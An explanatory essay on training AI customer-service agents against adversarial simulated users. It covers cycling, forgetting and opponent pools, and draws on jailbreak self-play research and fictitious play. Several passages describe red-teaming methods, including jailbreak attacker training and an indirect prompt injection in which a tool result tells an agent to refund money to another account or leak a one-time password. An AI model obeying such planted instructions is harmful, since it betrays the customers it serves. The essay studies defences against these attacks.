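# Cycling, Forgetting and Opponent Pools When AI Agents Are Trained Against Adversarial Simulated Users

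## How an agent and a simulated user are trained against each other, and what can go wrong

Here, a customer-service agent is a language model that talks with customers and can call tools, which are software functions that look up an account, dispute a charge or move money. Developers can train such an agent on practice conversations. Real customers' records are private and expensive to label, so a second language model, called the simulated user or simulator, often plays the customer. The simulator is adversarial if it is rewarded for making the agent fail. Developers hope that the simulator will keep finding weaknesses, the agent will keep learning to fix them, and the trained agent will be able to handle difficult customers it has never encountered.

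Whether this training works depends a good deal on which simulated users the agent faces. If it trains only against the newest simulator, it may fix a current weakness in a way that brings back an earlier one. Developers can reuse old simulators, maintain a population of them, store their most effective tactics, or keep the simulator fixed. Researchers disagree about which approach is best.

The training method is reinforcement learning. A model acts, a scoring rule gives the result a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) defines a policy as a mapping from situations to actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability to everything it might write next, given the conversation so far.

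### One round of training

In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) built a fairly simple version of the training loop for a bank. Their agent is a 3-billion-parameter model with six tools, and their simulator is a 7-billion-parameter model.

A round starts with dialogues between the simulator and the agent. The simulator receives a hidden intent, such as an unrecognised charge or a declined card, and opens the call without naming it. The agent sees only the conversation. At each turn it can speak, use a tool or end the call, but it must look up the account before doing anything else. One batch is 180 calls, 18 for each of ten scenarios.

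Both sides are then scored. The agent earns 1 point for picking the right tool and loses 1 for a wrong one, or 1.5 for a tool that doesn't exist. It loses 1.2 for skipping the identity check and 1.8 for never reaching the tool the customer needed. A third model, which stays fixed throughout, judges the call as a whole. The simulator earns most of its reward when the agent picks the wrong tool, and some for sounding like a real customer and for not stating its intent outright.

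Next, one side learns while the other side's weights stay frozen. The learner trains on recent transcripts, 70% failures and 30% successes, which the researchers split so that each of its decision points becomes a separate exercise. The agent writes 16 alternative replies for each exercise, and the simulator writes 8 when its turn comes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each reply's reward with the average of its group and adjusts the weights to make the better replies more likely. After 80 such steps, the researchers save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and send it back for another 180 calls. Then the two sides swap roles. In the published run, the agent trained first, then the simulator, then each of them once more.

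This turn-taking is called alternating optimization, and the turns can be much shorter. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into harmful answers) and another to resist them, giving each a single GRPO step before swapping. Other systems don't strictly alternate. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a car-sales agent and its customer in the same run, but updates the customer half as often and at a tenth of the agent's learning rate.

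A best response is the highest-scoring policy available to the learner against its frozen opponent. Each phase trains the learner toward a best response, though eighty steps probably won't get it there. Following best responses from round to round is still the easiest way to see where the loop leads.

### Why customer service is not quite a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two rewards always add up to zero. A game whose rewards always add up to some other fixed number is the same for practical purposes, because subtracting a constant from a player's score doesn't change either player's best move. All other games are called general-sum.

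The clearest zero-sum case among language models comes from jailbreak training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from a single score between −1 and 1 that the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. They prove a safety guarantee for this game at its Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing alone. In actual training, however, they also reward both sides for correct formatting and the attacker for keeping the original intent of the prompt it rewrites. Yu and colleagues also start with a zero-sum game and add attacker rewards for format and variety, which they state makes the game general-sum.

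With a simulated customer, the departure from a zero-sum game goes beyond formatting. A simulator rewarded only for the agent's failure could ask for the impossible, contradict itself or talk nonsense, and the agent would learn nothing useful from losing. Designers therefore have to reward or enforce something else. Narayanan and colleagues reward realism, so both sides earn something from a lifelike call that the agent handles well. The method in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tests agents without training them, holds the customer's hidden goal fixed and searches only over conversational tactics. Wang and colleagues move furthest from zero-sum by rewarding their customer for behaving realistically and deciding rationally, and not directly for defeating the salesperson.

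Rewards can also fail to sum to zero because the agent can do badly in more than one way. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that hides instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets −1, which sum to zero. If a correctly formatted attack fails, the attacker gets 0.05, and the agent gets 1 for finishing the user's task or −0.2 for not finishing it, so the rewards sum to 1.05 or −0.15. An agent that avoids the attack by doing nothing is therefore penalized, but the attacker gets no more than if the agent had finished the task.

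This matters because the convergence theorems mostly cover purely zero-sum games. According to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything; with hidden information or general-sum rewards, both of which are present in a call to the bank, it can oscillate and produce policies that are easy to exploit.

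### An example that goes round in circles

Hidden information alone can cause trouble, even when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose the simulator's reward is the agent's failure rate, and the agent can choose among three habits. It can act at once on the first plausible reading of a request (a1), ask questions until the request is clear (a2), or hand the call to a human specialist at the first sign of anything odd (a3). The simulator has three tactics. It can play a customer in a hurry, with a simple request and no patience for questions (s1); a customer who buries a routine request in an alarming story (s2); or an impostor who has someone's details and wants money moved (s3). Each table cell gives the share of calls the agent handles correctly.

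| | s1: hurried customer | s2: alarming story | s3: impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: acts at once | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a2: asks questions | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| a3: hands over | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented, but the general idea is real. Narayanan and colleagues print a call that corresponds to a3 losing to s2. The trained simulator reports a duplicate charge but expresses doubt about whether it ordered two drinks, and the agent transfers the call to a human when it should have filed a dispute.

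The cycle can start with an agent that acts at once (a1). The simulator trains against it and learns to play impostors (s3), the customers this agent handles worst, so success falls to 0.3. The agent then learns to hand calls over (a3), which raises success to 0.9. The simulator switches to alarming stories about routine matters (s2), which the agent escalates needlessly, and success falls back to 0.3. The agent learns to ask questions (a2), and success returns to 0.9. The simulator then plays customers in a hurry (s1), who hang up when they are asked so many questions, and success drops to 0.3 again. The agent's best response to these customers is to act at once (a1), so the cycle repeats for as long as training continues.

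After six training phases, the agent is as vulnerable as it was at the start, because each of its three habits has a worst case of 0.3. A developer who measures success only after the agent's turn sees 0.9 every time and may think the agent is nearly finished, while one who measures only after the simulator's turn always sees 0.3.

The agent does better with a mixture, a rule for picking among policies at random in fixed proportions, here by rolling a die at the start of each call. With equal proportions, the agent's success against the hurried customer is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6, and the other two columns give the same result. Even a simulator that knows the proportions cannot push success below 0.6. The agent cannot guarantee more than that, because a simulator that mixes its three tactics equally holds every habit to 0.6, so 0.6 is the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is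 how far its success falls below this value against the simulator's best response. It is 0.3 for each single habit and zero for the equal mixture. However, the mixture never scores 0.9 against any customer, so it would look like a step backwards on a dashboard that shows only the current matchup.

The loop will not find this mixture by itself, because each tactic has a single habit that works best against it. The loop would also miss a better solution if one existed. If a fourth habit scored 0.8 against all three tactics, a bank would clearly want the agent to use it, but the agent would never adopt it because one of the other three habits always scores 0.9 against the simulator's current tactic.

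All this assumes that progress against one opponent need not carry over to the next. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive when each player has a rating and the difference in ratings determines the result. In such a game, beating the latest opponent means improving against all of them. In a cyclic game, wins against some opponents come with losses against others. They prove that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. That class includes only symmetric games, where both players choose from the same set of policies, so a bank agent and its customer strictly fall outside it, but the intuition still applies well enough. Subtracting 0.6 from every cell of the table makes each row and each column add up to zero, so the table has only a cyclic part, and no habit is better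 on average than any other habit, nor any tactic than any other tactic.

Real training has some of both, so an agent can cycle on one dimension while making steady progress on another. For example, an agent that learns to verify identity first gets better against practically everyone. In the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, the share of test calls in which the agent verified identity first rose from 58% to 83%, though these figures are rough because there were only 12 scenarios.

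The table also assumes that the agent has to settle on a habit before it can tell who is calling. If it could recognise an impostor in the first few sentences, it would hand over the impostors, question the confusing callers, serve the hurried ones at once, and score 0.9 throughout, and the cycle would disappear. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or imperfect information, such as poker. How closely the example resembles a real bank therefore depends on how much an agent can find out before it commits, and capable models may be able to find out quite a lot.

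Narayanan and colleagues argue that their design avoids cycling because only one side trains at a time. The example shows that this doesn't hold in general, since it cycled even though one side was frozen in every phase. Freezing one side gives the learner a fixed target within a phase, but the targets can still cycle from one phase to the next.

The five matches don't show whether their system cycled. The agent's win rates were 0.59, 0.68, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.62, falling each time the simulator had just trained and rising each time the agent had. This resembles a milder version of the swing between 0.3 and 0.9, but any two learners that take turns training will produce a zigzag like this, even if both are steadily improving. Most of the steps are also within the noise, since the standard deviation is 0.08 per match. Distinguishing cycling from steady improvement would require a match between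 the final agent and the first simulator, which wasn't among the five.

### Cycling, forgetting and overfitting are different failures

These problems need different evidence, though they are easy to treat as one because researchers often mention them together and the example contains all of them.

Overfitting to the latest opponent can be seen in a single checkpoint by testing it against more than one opponent. For example, the agent that has just learned to hand calls over scores 0.9 against impostors, its current training partner, and an average of 0.45 against the other two tactics. Wang and colleagues measured something close to this in a bargaining game over books, hats and balls, with agents that trained against a frozen partner. One agent reached a deal in 89.7% of games with its training partner, 79.4% with an unfamiliar model, 59.6% with another, and 56.3% with a copy of itself.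 A second agent, with a stronger training partner, reached a deal in 86.4% of games with that partner and 88.4% with an unfamiliar model, but only 46.2% with a copy of itself. The gap therefore depends heavily on the other opponent. Play against a copy is also a slightly odd test of overfitting, since two stubborn bargainers may deadlock even if neither has overfitted.

Attackers overfit too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's report on a model trained to attack other models, found that an attacker that trained alone was effective mainly against the defender it had trained against, and less effective against others.

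Measuring forgetting requires two checkpoints of the agent and an old opponent to test them against. The agent that acted at once handled 0.9 of hurried customers; two updates later, when it asks questions, it handles 0.3 of them. Yu and colleagues measure forgetting by replaying the attacks that succeeded against an earlier defender against the current one, and they count it as forgetting if the average success rate has risen by more than a set tolerance. This is sensible, but the result depends on when one collects the attacks. If one collects them just after the simulator's turn, when impostors are beating the agent that acts at once, they already succeed 0.7 of the time. That is the highest rate in the table, so the statistic can never rise above zero, however many times the loop repeats. If one collects them a phase later, when the agent has learned to hand over and impostors succeed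 only 0.1 of the time, the statistic rises to 0.3 and then to 0.6. The statistic also misses the clearest cases of forgetting, in which the agent loses a defence that used to stop an attack every time, because those attacks never enter the collection.

Cycling is a property of the whole sequence of strategies. Each strategy beats only the one before it, and an earlier one comes back because it beats the current opponent. An agent can forget without cycling. If the simulator never returns to hurried customers, the agent isn't trained to handle them again, and the loss goes unnoticed until real hurried customers call. An agent can also overfit without forgetting, if it never knew how to handle the other customers.

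In the banking example, the agent abandons its policy of acting immediately because that is the worst policy against impostors. An agent with perfect memory would make the same change. This order is closer to the reverse of the usual account, in which forgetting comes first. For example, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of a system that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, describes an agent that forgets how to beat a previous version of itself and ends up "chasing its tail".

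This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes as a model losing competence at one task when it trains on another. Catastrophic forgetting involves no opponent and can happen even when the two skills are compatible, because the new training overwrites weights that the old skill relied on. The two kinds of forgetting call for different remedies. Rehearsing some old conversations should restore a skill lost to overwriting, with little harm to the new one. When the game itself causes the loss, rehearsal forces a compromise, like the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the example.

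Reasonable evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of the network kind than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found this across two model families and tasks from instruction following to arithmetic, and traced the advantage to the model's learning from its own outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same result after training dozens of models with each method. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of one 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuitry behind earlier abilities but learned the new task more slowly. This is mildly reassuring, since the loops described here run mainly on reinforcement learning. But these experiments measure whether a model keeps its general abilities after learning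 a new task. None of them includes an opponent that makes the old behaviour a losing one, so they are not evidence that reinforcement learning protects against the forgetting in the banking example.

### Adversaries who write into tool outputs

Some of the best measurements come from indirect prompt injection, a related problem in which the adversary is someone other than the user. For example, an honest customer asks about recent payments, the agent calls its transactions tool, and the reference line of one payment contains an instruction to refund the money to a different account. Wallace and colleagues distinguish this from direct injection, where the user types the attack into the chat.

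The two adversaries are much alike for training purposes. Each puts text in front of the agent, earns reward when the agent goes wrong, and can adapt. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work uses the agent's reaction to one planted instruction to rewrite the next, much as an adversarial customer would try a different story. Researchers can freeze either adversary, save checkpoints of it, and draw old versions from a pool, so a finding about pools in one setting is some evidence about the other.

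Customers differ from tool outputs, however, in their authority over the agent. Models like OpenAI's learn to rank instructions by source, with the system's operator first, then the developer, the user and finally tool outputs. Instructions inside a tool output have no authority, so the agent can safely ignore all of them and still use the facts around them. It can't treat customers' requests this way because it is there to do what customers ask, within limits, and the same sentence may come from an impostor or from someone whose card was stolen.

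That probably makes the tool-output game more transitive than the customer game. An agent that can learn to reliably apply the rule "never take orders from a tool result" will resist nearly every injection, but no comparable rule exists for customers. If so, results from injection training will tend to understate how much cycling to expect with adversarial users and overstate how well a defence carries over to new users.

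Customers and injection attackers also differ in smaller ways. A customer speaks at every turn, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker can write only at certain places in the tool results, and only once at each. Injection also involves a third party, the real user, whose task can succeed at the same time as the attack. For example, the agent can complete a purchase and leak a one-time password while doing so.

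### Five views on whom to train against

One view, which Liu and colleagues follow, is that the agent should always face the newest opponent, because only an opponent that has adapted to the agent's current defences can show where they still fail. Others favour training it against a mixture of past and present opponents. This idea goes back to fictitious play (responding to the average of everything the opponent has done so far), and Zhang and colleagues apply it by drawing saved checkpoints of both sides. For StarCraft, DeepMind used a managed population called the League, in which some members try to beat everyone and others are trained only to expose the main agent's flaws. Yu and colleagues keep an archive of successful attacks and replay those, which doesn't require the old attackers. Another view is that the simulator shouldn't change while the agent learns. *MIMESIS* (2026) takes this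 approach by training a simulated user first and freezing it before training the agent.

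## The case for training against the latest opponent only

Keeping old simulators in training leaves the agent fewer practice calls for its current weaknesses. This is worthwhile only if learning to handle the new simulator makes the agent worse with the old ones. There is a good argument that this needn't happen, because the agent reads what the user said before it replies.

### The agent moves second

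The cycle in the banking example disappears if the agent can recognise each tactic and respond with the habit that suits it, because the simulator then gains nothing by switching. The agent can learn this policy while training against only the latest simulator. Suppose it starts by acting at once for everyone, and so correctly handles 0.9 of hurried customers, 0.6 of callers with alarming stories and 0.3 of impostors. The simulator plays impostors, and the agent learns to hand over callers who talk like them without changing its other replies. The simulator's best tactic is then the alarming story, which the agent still handles correctly only 0.6 of the time, so the agent learns to question those callers. After two updates, it scores 0.9 against all three tactics without training against any stored simulators.

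This works only if the agent can change one reply without changing the others, as it could if its policy were a lookup table with one entry per message. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use such a table to make the argument formally for jailbreaks in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The defender's best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on which attacker wrote the prompt, so the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, each with exactly one solution.

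A language model uses the same weights for all its replies, so training on impostors can change how it treats hurried customers. This kind of forgetting, called overwriting, seems to be fairly mild under reinforcement learning. Still, Paulus and colleagues keep some of the past in their most stable versions, which generate training data with moving averages of each side's recent weights. Each side therefore faces a slightly smoothed version of its opponent.

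If the argument holds, an opponent matters only as a source of difficult messages, and the newest simulator should be the best source because it has adapted to the agent's current defences. Liu and colleagues have some evidence for this from jailbreak training. Their system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way and another copy against a fixed set of attack prompts. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the Self-RedTeam model gave harmful replies 27% of the time, compared with 51% for the copy trained on fixed prompts. But they didn't train a defender against old attackers as well as the new one, so the result supports using an adaptive attacker and leaves open whether adding older ones would help.

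They also found that an attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30%. Adaptation doesn't always keep attacks varied, though. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training the attacker and the defender, and found that the attacks became increasingly alike. They think this may leave the defender weaker against new attacks.

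### What the equilibrium theorems prove

According to the theorem behind Self-RedTeam, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. In the game Liu and colleagues analyse, an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. They assume a bare refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful.

Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender has an unsafe reply to at least one prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so the defender's equilibrium score can't be higher than −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its policy, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

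In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models and prove a stronger result. They point out that when the defender picks its replies at random, Self-RedTeam's theorem holds only on average. For example, a defender that gives an unsafe reply one time in three and a perfect reply otherwise satisfies the theorem, because its average score is 1/3.

They solve this with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's policy must be the best possible for every prompt the attacker could send, including prompts it never sends. They assume that every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. The defender gets the highest possible average score on a prompt only if every reply it might give ties for best. Since the fallback scores at least 0, these replies do too, so they are all safe.

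This is about the strongest case for keeping no history. A defender at this equilibrium has the best reply to every prompt, whoever sends it, so it has not forgotten how to handle any old attacker.

Reaching the equilibrium is difficult. Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to one. Wen and colleagues say that computing theirs exactly is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by switching which side they train every 15 steps. At equilibrium, the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, but training directly improves only its replies to prompts that the current attacker writes. Its replies to other prompts can get worse unnoticed, and a stored attacker could help detect this.

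Wen and colleagues ran the relevant kind of check by playing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. They report that the attacker improved early on, the defender quickly adapted, and the contest then settled into what they interpret as an equilibrium. It could also have settled because the attacker stopped finding new attacks, and testing defenders against attackers from the same training process can't distinguish the two explanations.

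In another MAGIC test, a trained and an untrained attacker each rewrote 600 harmful requests once. Against the original 7-billion-parameter model, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained one 37.3%. Against the final defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%, a difference of nine requests, which is within the noise. This is mildly reassuring, since the defender resists a simple attacker about as well as the one it trained with. But MAGIC's attacker learned from example attacks before the contest began, so the untrained attacker isn't an earlier version from the same run.

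MAGIC's results also complicate the idea that the newest attacker makes the best training partner. A defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful replies to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 19.8% under full MAGIC, which trains both models. The adaptive attacker did improve helpfulness. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, the defender complied with 94.5% of these requests under full MAGIC and 81.2% when trained against the frozen attacker.

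### A bank can't fall back on refusal

Both theorems require a reply that is acceptable whatever the prompt. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, where the agent can always refuse. In MAGIC's scoring, a defender that refuses a harmless question loses 0.5 for the refusal but gains 1 for staying harmless, so the refusal still counts as safe. The requirement is not reasonable for a bank's agent, which would be useless if it refused every request.

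The nearest equivalent is to transfer the caller to a human. In the bank that Narayanan and colleagues simulate, this is the right response to 38 of the 78 customer intents, and the agent loses reward for doing it on the other 40. In the banking example, transferring every caller has a worst case of 0.3, so a proof of the same kind would guarantee only that the agent handles at least 0.3 of calls.

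Even for jailbreaks, the defender cannot fall back on refusing everything once it has to be useful. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to defenders that must not refuse harmless requests, and say that the guarantee applies unchanged. But the original proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. They could repair the proof with a defender that refuses only harmful requests, but they would then have to assume that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a large part of what training is supposed to teach it.

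### Two users can say the same words

The second-mover argument also requires that the agent can infer the user's tactic from the user's words. In the game that Paulus and colleagues study, an attacker rewrites a request that may be harmful or harmless, and the defender sees only the rewritten version. But the optimal reply they derive also depends on the original request and its category. This matters little in their setting because a judge rejects rewrites that change the original's meaning, so the defender should still be able to tell from the rewrite whether the request is harmful.

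A bank's agent may be unable to tell a customer from an impostor by the text alone, since either could send the same request to move savings to a new account after losing a phone. Suppose that the hurried customers and impostors in the banking example sound identical, and that a share q of them are impostors. An agent that acts at once handles 0.9 − 0.6q of these calls, and one that hands them over handles 0.6 + 0.3q. The agent should therefore act at once if fewer than a third of the callers are impostors, and hand the calls over if more than a third are. The best reply depends on the share of impostors, which the simulator can change at any time.

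So the cycle returns in a smaller form. If the agent acts at once, the simulator sends impostors and success falls to 0.3. When the agent learns to hand these calls over, the simulator sends hurried customers and success is 0.6. The agent then goes back to acting at once, and the impostors return. The most the agent can guarantee is a success rate of 0.7, by acting at once on a random third of these calls and handing over the rest. That is better than the 0.6 it could guarantee when it recognised nobody, but well short of 0.9. Training against the latest simulator alone won't find this mixture, for the same reason as before.

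A real agent can try to find out more before it commits, but the caller also learns from the exchange. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreak conversations in the opposite order, with the defender committing to a reply in each round and the attacker reading it before writing the next prompt. An impostor who hears a security question can likewise adjust the story. Because both sides can respond to each other over a whole call, the agent's advantage probably depends on evidence that the caller can't easily fake, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

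### Stopping when win rates settle

Developers who keep no history usually add some other protection. RL-ADA, built by Narayanan and colleagues, trains only the weaker side after each match and includes 30% successful calls in its training mix to prevent catastrophic forgetting. These calls should help with overwriting, but they come from recent matches, so the agent rehearses only what the current simulator still tests. The ten scenarios stay the same throughout, so the agent keeps seeing every type of problem, though always in the current simulator's style.

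The matches cover five of the nine possible pairings between the three agent versions and the three simulator versions. Each number below is the agent's win rate.

| | First simulator | Second simulator | Third simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.59 | not played | not played |
| Second agent | 0.68 | 0.56 | not played |
| Third agent | not played | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The bottom-left cell is the missing match that would show whether the final agent can still handle the first simulator.

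The researchers also compared the first and last agents on 12 fixed scenarios. The first agent chose the right tool in 75% of them, and the last in 100%. Outright passes, which also required checking identity first and ending the call properly, rose from 25% to 50%. Both agents failed 33% of the scenarios, the first because it chose the wrong tools and the last because it made procedural and conversational mistakes. This is decent evidence of progress for such a small test. But the last agent was still losing 38% of its calls against the latest simulator, so the fixed scenarios are probably easier, and they can't replace the missing match.

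Training stops once the agent has won at least 60% of calls in two consecutive matches and its win rate has changed by no more than 0.05 since the previous match. It runs for at least three matches and at most eight. The last two win rates, 0.64 and 0.62, met these conditions. Narayanan and colleagues present the rule as a practical substitute for measuring exploitability, because finding the simulator's exact best response is intractable.

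One problem with the rule is that its threshold of 0.05 is smaller than the noise. If the true win rate hadn't changed, two measured win rates, each with a standard deviation of 0.08, would fall within 0.05 of each other about 34% of the time. If it had changed by 0.10, they would still do so about 24% of the time. The rule can therefore barely distinguish a stable agent from one that is still changing. The researchers treat differences below about 0.10 as showing only a direction.

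Longer matches would reduce the noise, but they still wouldn't measure exploitability, which depends on how the agent does against the simulator's best response. A match measures only how it does against one simulator. If the agent's win rate against that simulator is 0.62, a better simulator might hold it to 0.3. When the win rate barely changes after the simulator trains, the agent may have become hard to exploit, or the simulator may have learned very little.

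This simulator may have learned very little. The researchers sorted about 50 of its opening lines per match by tactic. Before its last round of training, 37 stated the problem directly, 13 were vague and 2 were emotional. Afterwards the counts were 34, 16 and 2. These categories are coarse and could hide real changes, but the counts don't suggest that the simulator tried a wide range of tactics and found none that worked.

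A more convincing test would freeze the final agent, train several new simulators against it for much longer than 80 steps, and record the agent's lowest win rate against any of them. This would at least measure exploitability, though it could underestimate it because a stronger simulator might exist.

### Keeping the user rational

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MASP, a more elaborate attempt to train against an adapting user without storing earlier versions of that user. Its agents persuade people to donate to charity, give emotional support, respond with empathy or bargain over second-hand goods. In line with the second-mover argument, a separate model estimates from the conversation what the user currently believes, wants and intends to do, and the agent sees this estimate before it replies. The agent earns reward for moving the user towards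 a goal, such as deciding to donate, and loses reward when the estimate is inaccurate.

The user loses reward whenever the agent makes progress. To keep the user from rejecting everything, a judge model scores whether each reply is rational for someone in the user's state of mind, and the user earns more for rational replies. A rational user should give way if the agent offers a good reason and resist if it doesn't. However, in the published settings, this part of the reward has a weight of 0.5 in the charity task and zero in the other three, so in most of the experiments the user earned nothing for being rational.

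The researchers also freeze a copy of each side after it has learned to imitate human conversations. During the alternating updates that follow, each side is penalized for assigning probabilities that differ from those of its frozen copy. This preserves some history, in the form of one old checkpoint per side, but the checkpoint only limits how far a model can drift and never serves as an opponent.

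The clearest results come from 99 held-out charity conversations with a 4-billion-parameter agent. Against the adversarially trained "hard user", MASP's agent obtained a donation 78.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for an agent that had only imitated human conversations and 61.6% for one with MASP's planning aids but no adversarial self-play. The lead over the imitation agent is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 33. If only successes against a rational user are counted, the lead shrinks to 11 points and the interval includes zero. These intervals account for the choice of conversations but not for variation between training runs.

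Much of the improvement also depends on hand-designed aids that the agent uses during the test, namely an opening routine and prompts for closing the conversation. Without them, MASP's agent succeeds 62.6% of the time, only five points more than the imitation agent. Self-play and the aids evidently work well together, but self-play alone accounts for a small part of the improvement.

In the appendix, MASP's agent persuades an imitation-trained user, the kind that self-play started from, 85.9% of the time, so it hasn't lost the ability to handle its earliest kind of opponent. The researchers also tried a third simulator, which they don't identify, and the agent succeeded 73.7% of the time against the hardest of the three. Both results are encouraging, but the appendix has no test against users from the middle of training, although the two sides alternated for 100 rounds in the charity task.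 An agent could pass both tests and still have lost a defence that it needed in round 40.

Training against the latest opponent makes most sense when that opponent is also the most demanding, and in the bargaining task it wasn't. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that the seller produced by 40 rounds of adversarial self-play accepted deals that favoured the buyer more often than the imitation seller did, so they used the imitation seller, the agent's first opponent, as their hard user. The 4-billion-parameter agent got an acceptable deal from the self-play seller 68.9% of the time and from the imitation seller 62.1% of the time.

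## The case for training against a mixture of past opponents

In that bargaining task, the oldest opponent was the hardest. An agent that keeps training against earlier opponents still faces sellers like that one after newer sellers have become easier to deal with. Since 1951, when George Brown introduced fictitious play, game theorists have studied how much weight to give past rounds. Brown's rule weights all rounds equally, including the latest.

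### Fictitious play in the banking example

In fictitious play, two players repeat the same game, choosing their actions at the same time in each round. Each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as a fixed mixture and plays a best response to it.

The same rule can be written as a running average, as Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) do in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*. After t rounds:

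new average = t/(t + 1) × old average + 1/(t + 1) × new choice

The tenth choice therefore makes up a tenth of the average, and the thousandth choice makes up a thousandth. Training against only the latest opponent is the extreme case, where the newest choice makes up the whole average.

The banking example turns out to be rock-paper-scissors on a different scale. If we list the tactics in the order s2, s3, s1, subtract 0.6 from every success rate and divide by 0.3, we get the agent's payoffs in that game:

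| | s2: alarming story | s3: impostor | s1: hurried customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: acts at once | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| a2: asks questions | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a3: hands over | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can act at once (rock), ask questions (paper) or hand over (scissors). The simulated user can tell an alarming story (rock), be an impostor (paper) or be a hurried customer (scissors). The agent's success is 0.6 plus 0.3 times its payoff.

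Suppose the agent starts by acting at once and the simulator starts with an alarming story. In round 2, the agent asks questions and the simulator plays an impostor. An agent trained against only the latest simulator would start handing calls over in round 3. Under fictitious play, the agent keeps asking questions in rounds 3 and 4 (in round 4 on a tie), because alarming stories are still a large share of what it has seen. It starts handing calls over in round 5, after three impostors and one alarming story.

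*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the whole sequence. Each side plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 9k² rounds, the counts of rock, paper and scissors are 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k. For k = 10, that is 280, 300 and 320 out of 900. The best reply to this mixture gains 20/900 of a point per round, so a simulator with access to the agent's average proportions could lower success in the bank example by only 0.7 percentage points, from 60% to 59.3%.

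| Rounds | Times the agent chose a1, a2, a3 | Worst-case success of the average | Worst-case success of the latest habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.533 | 0.3 |
| 36 | 8, 12, 16 | 0.567 | 0.3 |
| 225 | 65, 75, 85 | 0.587 | 0.3 |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 0.593 | 0.3 |

The average policy gets steadily harder to exploit, while the latest policy doesn't improve. By round 900, the agent has handed over every call for 59 rounds and is about to switch to acting immediately for the next 61. These switches get further apart as training goes on, so the latest policy looks increasingly settled. Results against the current opponent don't reveal an upcoming switch either, because in this run both sides always make matching choices and success is 0.6 in every round.

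Fictitious play also finds the better solution that the latest-only loop missed. Suppose again that a fourth habit scores 0.8 against all three tactics. By round 3 the agent has seen one alarming story and one impostor. Asking questions would have averaged only 0.75 against those two, so the agent adopts the fourth habit. The agent still switches away from it at times, but the fourth habit's share of the average tends to 100%.

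### Why the average converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the two players' averages in fictitious play converge to the set of equilibria in every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. However the players start and however they break ties, the averages eventually come within any chosen distance of that set and stay there (Moon, 2026, *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*).

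Robinson's proof is by induction on the number of actions. For each agent action, we keep a running total of what it would have earned against everything the simulator has played. For each simulator action, we keep a running total of what the agent's past choices would have earned against it. The total gap is the agent's highest total minus the simulator's lowest. Dividing it by the number of rounds gives the duality gap, which is the sum of how exploitable the two players' average strategies are and is zero only at an equilibrium. So we need to show that the total gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

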